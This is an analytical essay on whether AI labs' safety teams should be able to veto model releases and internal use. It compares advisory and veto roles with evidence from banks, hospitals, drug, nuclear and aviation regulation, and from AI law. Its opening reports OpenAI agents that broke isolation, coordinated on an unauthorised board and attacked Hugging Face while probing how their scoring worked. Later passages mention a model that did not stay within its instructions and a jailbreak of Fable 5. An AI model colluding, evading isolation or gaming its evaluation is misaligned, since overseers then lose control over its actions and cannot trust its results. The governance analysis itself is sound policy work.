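METR investigated the incident and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

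Neither a veto over public release nor the displacement argument applies to OpenAI's test. If someone at OpenAI had stopped the test, no competitor would have run it instead, and the agents would not have carried out that attack on Hugging Face. A veto that covers internal deployment can therefore prevent some harm that competitors would not cause instead.

The labs' written rules already cover some internal development and use. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what its systems can do. It also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment if the model has High cyber capabilities. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy still makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving development decisions as well as deployments. But OpenAI's commitments to Delaware's attorney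 general describe its board committee's power in terms of releases.

Extending a veto to internal use would strengthen the race version of the objection. A lab that blocks only public release loses sales but little progress. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. A lab that stopped using its best model internally would slow its own research while competitors continued with theirs.

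Anthropic is testing a limited version of such a restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable successors, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab and to let the government block dangerous models. A lab with a lead of only a few months could lose much of it by waiting 90 days if its rivals did not wait too, but it would lose much less by waiting 14 days.

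Even the shorter wait depends on Anthropic deciding for itself which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that no one outside the company oversees this decision, and safety work can be hard to separate from other research. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and a better research assistant.

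## Whether advice without a veto changes decisions

Most opponents of a veto would still give the safety team an advisory role. In the worked example, the choice between advice and a veto depended largely on whether executives ignore mistaken warnings more often than correct ones. AI companies have published little evidence that would settle this, but researchers have studied how reviewers affect decisions in banks and hospitals.

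### The case for an adviser

Supporters of an advisory role argue that engineers will tell an adviser about a problem because the adviser can help fix it and can't stop the launch. If the adviser could block the release, engineers would have a reason to share only what the rules require and to describe doubtful results favorably. The safety team would then lose some of the information it needs to use its veto well.

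Opponents of a veto also argue that advice keeps executives responsible for release decisions, as they should be. An executive who has to decide must read the evidence and answer for the result. Once a release needs a reviewer's approval, the executive can treat that approval as proof that the model is safe, and can blame the reviewer after an accident. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suspected a similar effect at American banks, where trading managers seemed to police themselves less once the bank had a chief risk officer.

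### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

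In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could lead to something worse. The subordinate therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though he has no right to make it.

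To take invented figures, if a chief executive were well informed about 30% of releases and the safety team about 80%, the team's advice would settle the 56% that only the team understood. With formal authority, the team would settle all 80%. The difference is the 24% that both sides understand, and a veto matters only when they disagree about one of those releases.

Advice without a veto would probably carry the least weight on the most important releases. Executives study a flagship model closely and form their own view because so much revenue depends on it, but they leave minor updates to their staff. This is the opposite of what a company worried about rare disasters needs, though an executive who has studied the evidence may be right to disagree with the safety team.

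A subordinate gains less from investigating if an informed boss can overrule him. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that giving him the right to decide increases his initiative, though the boss loses control. A safety team that expects leadership to overrule it might likewise test less thoroughly.

The model only partly supports the argument about openness. People may tell a boss less if she has formal authority and her aims are very different from theirs, because she could use the information against them. If their aims are similar, her authority can make them more open. Engineers whose bonuses depend on a launch date would probably be guarded with a safety team that could stop it. But an adviser whose recommendations leadership nearly always follows has real authority, and the engineers have almost as much reason to be guarded with her, so advisers hear the most when leadership is least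 likely to follow their advice.

### How people respond to control

In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) let one player set a minimum contribution before another player chose how much to contribute. Most people in the second role contributed less when the first player set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from later experiments in several countries as mixed. Some people work less under control, but researchers disagree about whether the loss is large enough to outweigh the benefit.

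A minimum level of effort is quite different from a second person checking for danger. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines a closer case at six Swiss banks, where loan officers rated the creditworthiness of small businesses on a scale of 1 to 8. They had some discretion, partly because they answered seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management. A credit officer had to approve about 77% of the 10,568 ratings. Unlike the loan officers, credit officers had no stake in lending more.

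Loan officers contributed just as much of their own judgment when they needed approval, but they used it to make their clients look better. About one in five of the ratings that needed approval was a notch higher than it would otherwise have been. Credit officers expected this and lowered some ratings, but reversed only about one in eight of those inflated by a notch. The more experienced loan officers had learned to inflate their answers to the seven questions, and credit officers rarely corrected those answers. Brown and colleagues found that the approval requirement did not make the ratings more informative.

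This is the best evidence for the claim that people tell a gatekeeper less of the truth. It is not conclusive, because most of the banks required approval for nearly all ratings or almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the result. At the one bank with many ratings that needed approval and many that didn't, the effect was smaller and uncertain once the researchers accounted for loan officers' experience. Brown and colleagues also compared approval with no review, so loan officers might have inflated their clients' ratings just as much for an influential adviser.

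For an AI company, it probably matters where the safety team gets its information. A team that relies on the developers' account of a model is in much the same position as the Swiss credit officers. If it runs its own tests, the developers have less opportunity to skew the results.

### Mortgage approvals at a European bank

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) found a much better result from giving reviewers the power to refuse. It studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, and the bank's system calculated a credit rating and a loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves, but the riskier 11% needed approval from a risk manager, who worked from the documents and never spoke to the applicant.

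The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent but paid risk managers a fixed salary. When too many borrowers defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management rather than the loan officers. Supporters of an advisory role warn about this shift of responsibility.

Until April 2009, the bank required a risk manager's approval only for loans of more than the home's value. In May 2009, it extended the requirement to borrowers with weak ratings who wanted to borrow most of the home's value. This let Berg compare similar loans before and after the change. The table gives the share of borrowers who defaulted within two years on loans of 90–100% of the home's value.

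| Credit rating (higher is worse) | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no approval needed) | 4.36% (no approval needed) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no approval needed) | 2.54% (approval needed) |
| 7 | 17.44% (no approval needed) | 3.46% (approval needed) |
| 8 | 15.97% (no approval needed) | 4.84% (approval needed) |

Defaults fell in every group as the economy recovered, but they fell much further where the bank had begun to require approval. Borrowers rated 6 became less likely to default than borrowers with the better rating of 5. After allowing for the general improvement, Berg estimated that the requirement cut the odds of default by nearly 60%. When he compared loans just on either side of the new cutoff, the reduction was about two-thirds.

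Some loan officers changed the details they had entered so that an application would no longer need approval. This could have distorted the comparison, but when Berg used the original entries, the estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. Developers at an AI company could do something similar if they run the tests that determine whether a model needs review.

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw and usually answered within one or two days. In one case, a couple on fixed-term contracts with no savings to put in asked for €500,000. The risk manager requested their CVs, saw strong degrees and internships at well-known firms, and approved the loan. The bank also had an informal understanding with its risk managers that they would accept a certain share of applications, which limited excessive refusals. A lab that releases only a few frontier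 models a year could hardly set such a quota.

The study also provides a check on the worked example's assumption that reviewers stop 15% of good releases. Berg reports that about 15% of rejected applicants would have defaulted within two years, which is what one would expect if risk managers refused a fifth of applications and halved the default rate among the rest. Out of 100 applicants, of whom 5 would have defaulted, they would have refused 3 of those 5 and 17 of the other 95, stopping 60% of the bad loans and 18% of the good ones.

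Those refusals were worthwhile because defaults were so expensive. The bank expected to recover about 69% of such a loan after a default, and it earned a margin of roughly 1% a year on a good one. Over two years, the 3 defaults would have cost it nearly three times what the 17 good loans would have earned. Berg's own formula is based on risk managers refusing a third of applications, which implies a default rate of 10% among those they rejected. Even at that rate, the refusals would have saved the bank money.

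Berg compared loans that needed a risk manager's approval with loans that no risk manager saw. He did not study risk managers who could only advise, so his results do not show how much of the improvement came from the power to refuse and how much from a second look. Loan officers who earned more by lending more would have had little reason to follow unwelcome advice. In a lab with an advisory team, however, the decision is made by leaders, who have to consider more than the next launch.

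Roughly 900 borrowers in Berg's data defaulted within two years, so the bank could check whether its risk managers were refusing the right people. A safety team that blocks a model because it might help someone build a weapon gets no such feedback. The team may still be right, but the bank's results can't show that it would be as accurate as the risk managers.

### A risk officer's title and a risk officer's power

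After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed weak risk management at the banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) describes the argument that traders had exploited gaps in the banks' controls while risk managers were "unable or powerless" to restrain them. A veto would help only a risk manager who saw the danger but lacked the power to stop it. Supervisors from five countries reported in 2008 that the institutions that came through well had strong, independent risk staff, and that their senior managers and business units openly discussed how much risk to take.

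Ellul and Yerramilli tested this on the 74 largest publicly listed American bank holding companies. They scored each bank on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected the banking experience of the directors who oversaw risk and how often they met. Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. From 2000 to 2008, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score was associated with a 0.62-standard-deviation fall in its tail risk, a measure of how badly its shares did on the market's worst days.

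Cautious banks may simply be more likely to pay a risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and accounting for how its past risk affected its later choices, but these methods cannot do so entirely.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better test because it forced some banks to change how they oversee risk. Publicly traded banks with assets of at least $10 billion had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to adopt these arrangements with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's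 share price moved from day to day.

Neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect on risk. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it, in line with what Pernell and her colleagues had found for derivatives. Risk did fall after the Act became law, but other parts of the Act, such as its stress tests, could explain that. The years before the Act included the financial crisis, so share prices would probably have become less volatile anyway.

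Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that the new posts may have made no difference because banks treated the requirement as a nuisance and gave the officer no real power, or because the officer and committee members lacked the skill to catch serious problems. The legal requirements they list for the officer cover experience and reporting lines but do not include a right to block transactions. The officer had to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so even direct access to directors produced no measurable benefit.

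These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. A bank could meet the law's requirement by giving someone a title, but it scored high on the index only if that person was senior and well paid. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, high pay and direct access may have given some risk officers real authority without the formal right to refuse. An AI company that appoints a chief safety officer and changes nothing else should probably expect little benefit. But neither study recorded whether a risk officer could overrule the business, so neither shows that a veto would work better than a senior adviser.

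### Advice and approval in hospitals

Hospitals have tried both vetoes and advice to reduce the overuse of antibiotics. Some require doctors to get approval before prescribing certain drugs. Others let doctors prescribe freely and have a specialist review the case soon afterwards and recommend changes, which the doctor can refuse. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* notes that requiring approval can delay treatment and may lead doctors to use more of the drugs that don't need approval. Advice avoids the delay, but doctors follow only part of it, and it takes a lot of staff time.

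*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* reports a trial of both advice and approval for antibiotic prescriptions, with 2,692 patients. The hospitals found a strict approval rule unworkable and used a looser one. Under advice, patients received 925 days of antibiotic treatment for every 1,000 days in hospital, down from 965 in an earlier period. Under the looser approval rule, the figure barely changed, from 927 to 931, but that estimate was imprecise and does not rule out a fall as large as the one under advice. Pharmacists recommended moving to a narrower or milder treatment in 29% of cases under advice and 13% under approval, perhaps because advice came later, when they knew more about the patient.

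At three other hospitals, doctors followed most of the advice they received. *Prospective Audit and Feedback of Targeted Antimicrobials Use* found that they accepted 76% of recommendations in the United Arab Emirates. *Antibiotic Prescribing Trends Before and After Implementation of an Audit and Feedback* reported 80% in Tehran, and *The Impact of a Post-Prescription Review and Feedback Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* reported 88.5% in Lebanon. If executives followed 80% of safety advice, a veto would add little. In the worked example, advice would stop about 2.6 harmful releases for every 100 candidates, compared with 3.2 under a veto. A company can calculate its own rate from its safety team's past recommendations.

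Executives may well follow advice less often than doctors do. A doctor presumably loses nothing by switching to a milder antibiotic, whereas an executive who delays a launch may give up months of revenue. Late advice can also still help a doctor, who can change a prescription the next day, but it is no use to a company that has already published a model's weights.

Without using a veto, OpenAI's staff helped persuade the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but failed to stop the GPT-4o update. The testers who doubted GPT-4o had only an impression to offer, while the researchers worried about GPT-6.1 Astra could show that the model did not stay within its instructions. Leaders may therefore be most likely to dismiss warnings about dangers that are hard to test for, including some of the most serious ones. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face,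 when ignoring a warning would have been much harder to defend.

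## Whether outside regulation can replace an internal veto

People who want to keep the safety team advisory usually want a public regulator to have the power to block releases. A regulator can hold every developer in its territory to one standard, so a careful lab does not lose customers there to a careless one. Politicians appoint the regulator and answer to voters for what it does, and courts can overturn its decisions, whereas a company alone chooses its safety staff. A regulator can also take evidence from people the safety staff rarely meet, such as hospitals that want a model sooner or firms that fear criminals will use it against them.

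The displacement figures support part of this. If a regulator held back every American model at a certain level of ability, the next supplier would probably be Chinese. The low end of Amodei's estimate of the Chinese lag is six months. If the lag is at least that long, a six-month national block could not increase misuse under the earlier formula, while a six-month block at one lab could. But regulators face the same lopsided blame as a safety team, as the estimates of medicines lost to strict drug approval suggested.

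These are good reasons to have a regulator, but a company with a regulator may still need a veto of its own. The rulebooks of other dangerous industries, which have had regulators for decades, show whether those regulators also wanted someone inside the company who could refuse to go ahead.

### Drug factories

American drug regulators require companies to give an internal unit a veto over releases. Under the federal rule 21 CFR 211.22, which dates from 1978, every drug maker must have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also checks production records for errors and makes sure that someone has investigated any it finds. Nothing in the rule lets management sell a batch that the unit has rejected.

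The FDA decides once whether a drug may go on the market, and the unit then approves or rejects each batch. FDA staff could not inspect every batch, and a second approval for each one would probably add more delay than protection, much as a second veto holder did in the worked example.

A regulator and an AI company could divide the work in a similar way, with the regulator judging new frontier models and the company's staff judging later versions. But a drug maker's quality unit compares each batch with a specification that the FDA has already approved, so its staff can settle most disputes by testing the pills. No developer has a comparable specification for a frontier model, so an AI safety team would have to use much more judgment.

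The legal right also needs outside enforcement. In the FDA's yearly tallies of inspection findings, drug makers' failure to write down or follow the quality unit's procedures has long ranked at or near the top. The tallies don't show how common the failure is, because inspectors go more often to factories that worry them. Most of these citations concern procedures, and few are for managers overruling the unit. Still, after more than forty years, companies keep failing to run the unit as the rule requires, and the public knows this only because outside inspectors look. A quality unit also offers little protection if the records it checks are false. In 2013, the drug maker Ranbaxy's American arm pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA.

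In the European Union, one person can block the sale of a batch of drugs. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch meets the law and the terms of the drug's approval before the company can sell it. The directive sets the qualifications, normally a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. An employer who presses for a signature is therefore asking the person to risk a career, which makes refusal easier. The same threat could make a nervous person refuse too often, though the directive contains no evidence either way.

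Opponents worry that a veto lets executives shift blame to whoever approved the release. A law that created an internal veto could still hold executives liable, as American food and drug law does. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to subordinates. The court held that his authority to prevent the violation was enough to make him liable.

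### Nuclear plants and submarines

Nuclear regulators wrote a similar requirement in less absolute terms. The American quality rules for nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, date from 1970 and require that quality assurance staff have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems and check that they are fixed. The staff must report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule when those conflict with safety. The rules also provide for hold points, stages that work cannot pass until a designated inspector consents. The staff therefore have a veto at named points and the right to be heard everywhere else. An AI company could copy this arrangement by naming the stages of training and deployment that need consent.

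Nuclear safety rules did not save badly run projects. At the Zimmer plant in Ohio, the builders' quality records were so poor that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped safety-related construction in November 1982. The owners gave up on nuclear power there in 1984, with the plant about 97% complete, and converted it to burn coal. In a report to Congress that year on quality failures at several plants, the commission mainly blamed the utilities' managers. Zimmer's internal check had failed, and the regulator caught the failure late, at enormous expense to the owners.

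The US Navy has no outside regulator for its submarines, so it separated safety decisions from programme management within its own organisation. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. Within months, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure that submarine hulls keep the sea out and crews can recover from flooding. A programme manager controls the budget and schedule, but independent engineers decide which designs and repairs are technically acceptable. The manager can choose among the options they accept or wait, but cannot overrule them. A separate safety and quality office audits the work.

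The Navy usually cites its loss record as evidence for SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

That comparison overstates the programme's effect. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, and a fire and a collision caused two of them. At the post-war rate of three in 18 years, the Navy would have expected about ten more losses over the next 60 years, so safety improved a great deal, but better boats and training must explain part of the improvement. SUBSAFE's narrow scope probably also helped. It covers flooding and leaves most of the submarine to other programmes, so the engineers seldom refuse on matters of taste.

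### Boeing's delegated staff

Boeing's experience is the strongest warning against relying on an internal veto under a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Under the arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who certified on the FAA's behalf that its designs met the rules. They could refuse to certify a design, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

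Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had made it much more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know this. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

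In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report, 39% of the delegated staff who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for this role and banned interference with them. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the delegated staff's unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect the staff's pay and furlough ranking.

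Opponents of a veto can fairly cite Boeing as evidence that a formal right to refuse does little when the employer controls the refuser's career. The case is much weaker evidence for using regulation in place of an internal veto. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff because it had too few of its own, and it missed what the company concealed. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since developers know far more about their models than any official does.

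### When companies regulate themselves

A voluntary industry code is one possible substitute for a regulator. The American chemical industry tried one after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association had no effective way to punish those that didn't.

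King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, reduced their toxic emissions, relative to their size, more slowly than companies that had not joined. Joining may have given dirtier companies a respectable label without changing their behaviour much. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the code and found that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was about 16% higher.

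The code may have done some good, however. A companion study by the same two economists found that members had about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Companies had more reason to keep the promise about accidents, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on strangers. If AI companies behave similarly, they will take more care to prevent failures that hurt themselves, such as an agent crashing an internal server, than to stop criminals from using their models against other people.

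Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would find and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Self-policing therefore worked best where an outside regulator was already strong.

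In the Cleveland Fed's study, banks forced to appoint a risk officer became no safer. A regulator that only requires labs to appoint a veto holder may get someone with the title but no real power. Its inspectors also have to check what happens when that person refuses to approve a release.

### What AI law requires

The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the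 developer before acting. The law is therefore better suited to withdrawing a dangerous model than to preventing its release.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must give a board-level or similarly independent body oversight of those risks, and make a senior executive who does not also run research or product development responsible for monitoring them. This separates the monitor from the people who want to launch, much as SUBSAFE does, but the code does not give the monitor a right to block a release. Signatories file their main safety report by the time the model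 goes on sale, so the Commission may not see the full evidence until customers already have the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

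New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. As first passed, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that clause when it brought the law closer to California's. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI as a therapist. Officials can enforce a ban on one use without deciding whether the whole model is safe.

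A determined company could exploit weak spots in these laws. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so that it could file one submission "for the law" while following another. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer couldn't easily game.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a commitment by the companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Even this light form of outside pressure therefore relies on a body inside the company. Compliance depends entirely on goodwill, because a company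 that ignores its own board committee breaks no law. The chemical industry's experience suggests that some companies will ignore theirs.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Requirements inside the company | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can enforce the Act; signing the code is voluntary | Under the code, independent oversight and a risk executive outside research and product | Commission can require withdrawal or recall, but not prior approval |
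| California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework and governance, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety rules, rapid incident reports | None |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None |
| US export controls | Government used them against a released model in June 2026 | Nothing | Commerce Department can require a licence for access |

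### Amodei's proposal for a government block

Amodei called for a stronger government power twice in 2026. In June, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models* (2026), he proposed compulsory third-party testing and said the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it failed to meet high safety standards, as with aeroplanes. The comparison may also count against relying on outside regulation, because the aviation regulator lacked the staff to check Boeing.

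On 30 November, Amodei extended the idea from releases to training and internal use. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He proposed that the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words quoted by WPXI. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) explains that he prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for building safer technology. He suggested that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when to call a halt.

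Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), a Spanish-language summary, notes that Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. The thresholds would stop nearly everything if set at the level of today's models, but nothing for years if set far above it.

Amodei wants checks inside the company as well as the block. He proposes that developers assess their own risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. He would also require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, as in bank supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this voluntarily. Anthropic has already let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to CyberScoop. The evaluators can see the evidence early, but these accounts mention no right to stop a release.

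In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that federal rules should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that had passed every government test would then still have a financial reason to listen to its own staff.

### Objections to a government block

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, replied that the regulator would be a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects the leading labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out everyone else. This last objection is less convincing against Amodei's proposal, which would apply only to frontier companies, although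 a small company would face the rules once it caught up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that competition can make companies reckless, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself. His suspicion is a reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules alone, but it does not count against rules that officials write and courts can review.

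Trump has argued that strict rules could let China close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is to preserve the American lead by tightening limits on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Trump's argument is the displacement argument applied to countries, but a two-month hold on a model with a six-month lead would leave most of the lead intact.

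Speed is a problem for regulation in another sense. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Anthropic's policy proposal of the same name, published that month, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic experienced an example of what such power could look like.

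### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that blocked requests about sensitive parts of cybersecurity and biology. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). This applied to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reported that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, which it did that night.

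The government used export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods such as advanced chips. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence for each transfer and threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to Mint's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

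Anthropic said publicly that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak technique, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. It said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a large financial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a false stop.

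Officials did not hear both sides before the order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials beforehand, according to The US News' *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, three days after the shutdown. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so it could have wanted to help or hurt the company. Nothing made public shows that Jassy asked for a shutdown.

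In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic had sued. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation. But when officials don't have to give reasons, neither they nor the company can show whether the decision had an improper motive.

After two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply the models to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It had lifted the controls by 1 July but, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), still hadn't told the company why it had imposed them. Most customers lost the models for nearly three weeks. If a model stays current for a year, that is about 5% of its useful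 life, which was worth losing if the jailbreak was dangerous but not if Anthropic was right.

The US government can take a model off the market within hours, at least when it runs on the developer's own computers, but it has not shown that it can judge which models should be removed. The UK AI Security Institute has staff who can test frontier models but no legal power to block one. The European Commission has legal powers and can call on experts, but by December 2026 it had held those powers for only four months, and its procedure allows for discussion with the developer before it acts.

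None of these bodies could easily have stopped OpenAI's July test in time, because the first warnings appeared inside the company. A regulator with embedded evaluators might have learned of them sooner, but somebody would still have had to stop the test that week.

Congress could create a regulator with both the power and the expertise to replace an internal veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation, take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But any bill would also go to a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

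## How to write a veto that answers the objections

A company that wants a check on its releases before Congress acts will have to write one itself. It can use each objection to avoid a drafting mistake. A veto over every update would cause the delays opponents predict, and a veto held by someone the chief executive can fire would be little stronger than advice. The board should first decide what the veto covers, because a rule that suits three releases a year would be unworkable for three hundred.

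### Which releases and harms it covers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short, published list of actions that someone can stop, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Routine updates stay off the list, which answers most of the standstill objection and limits the veto to cases where the break-even ratio is low. Naming the harms in advance also leaves reviewers less room to enforce their own tastes.

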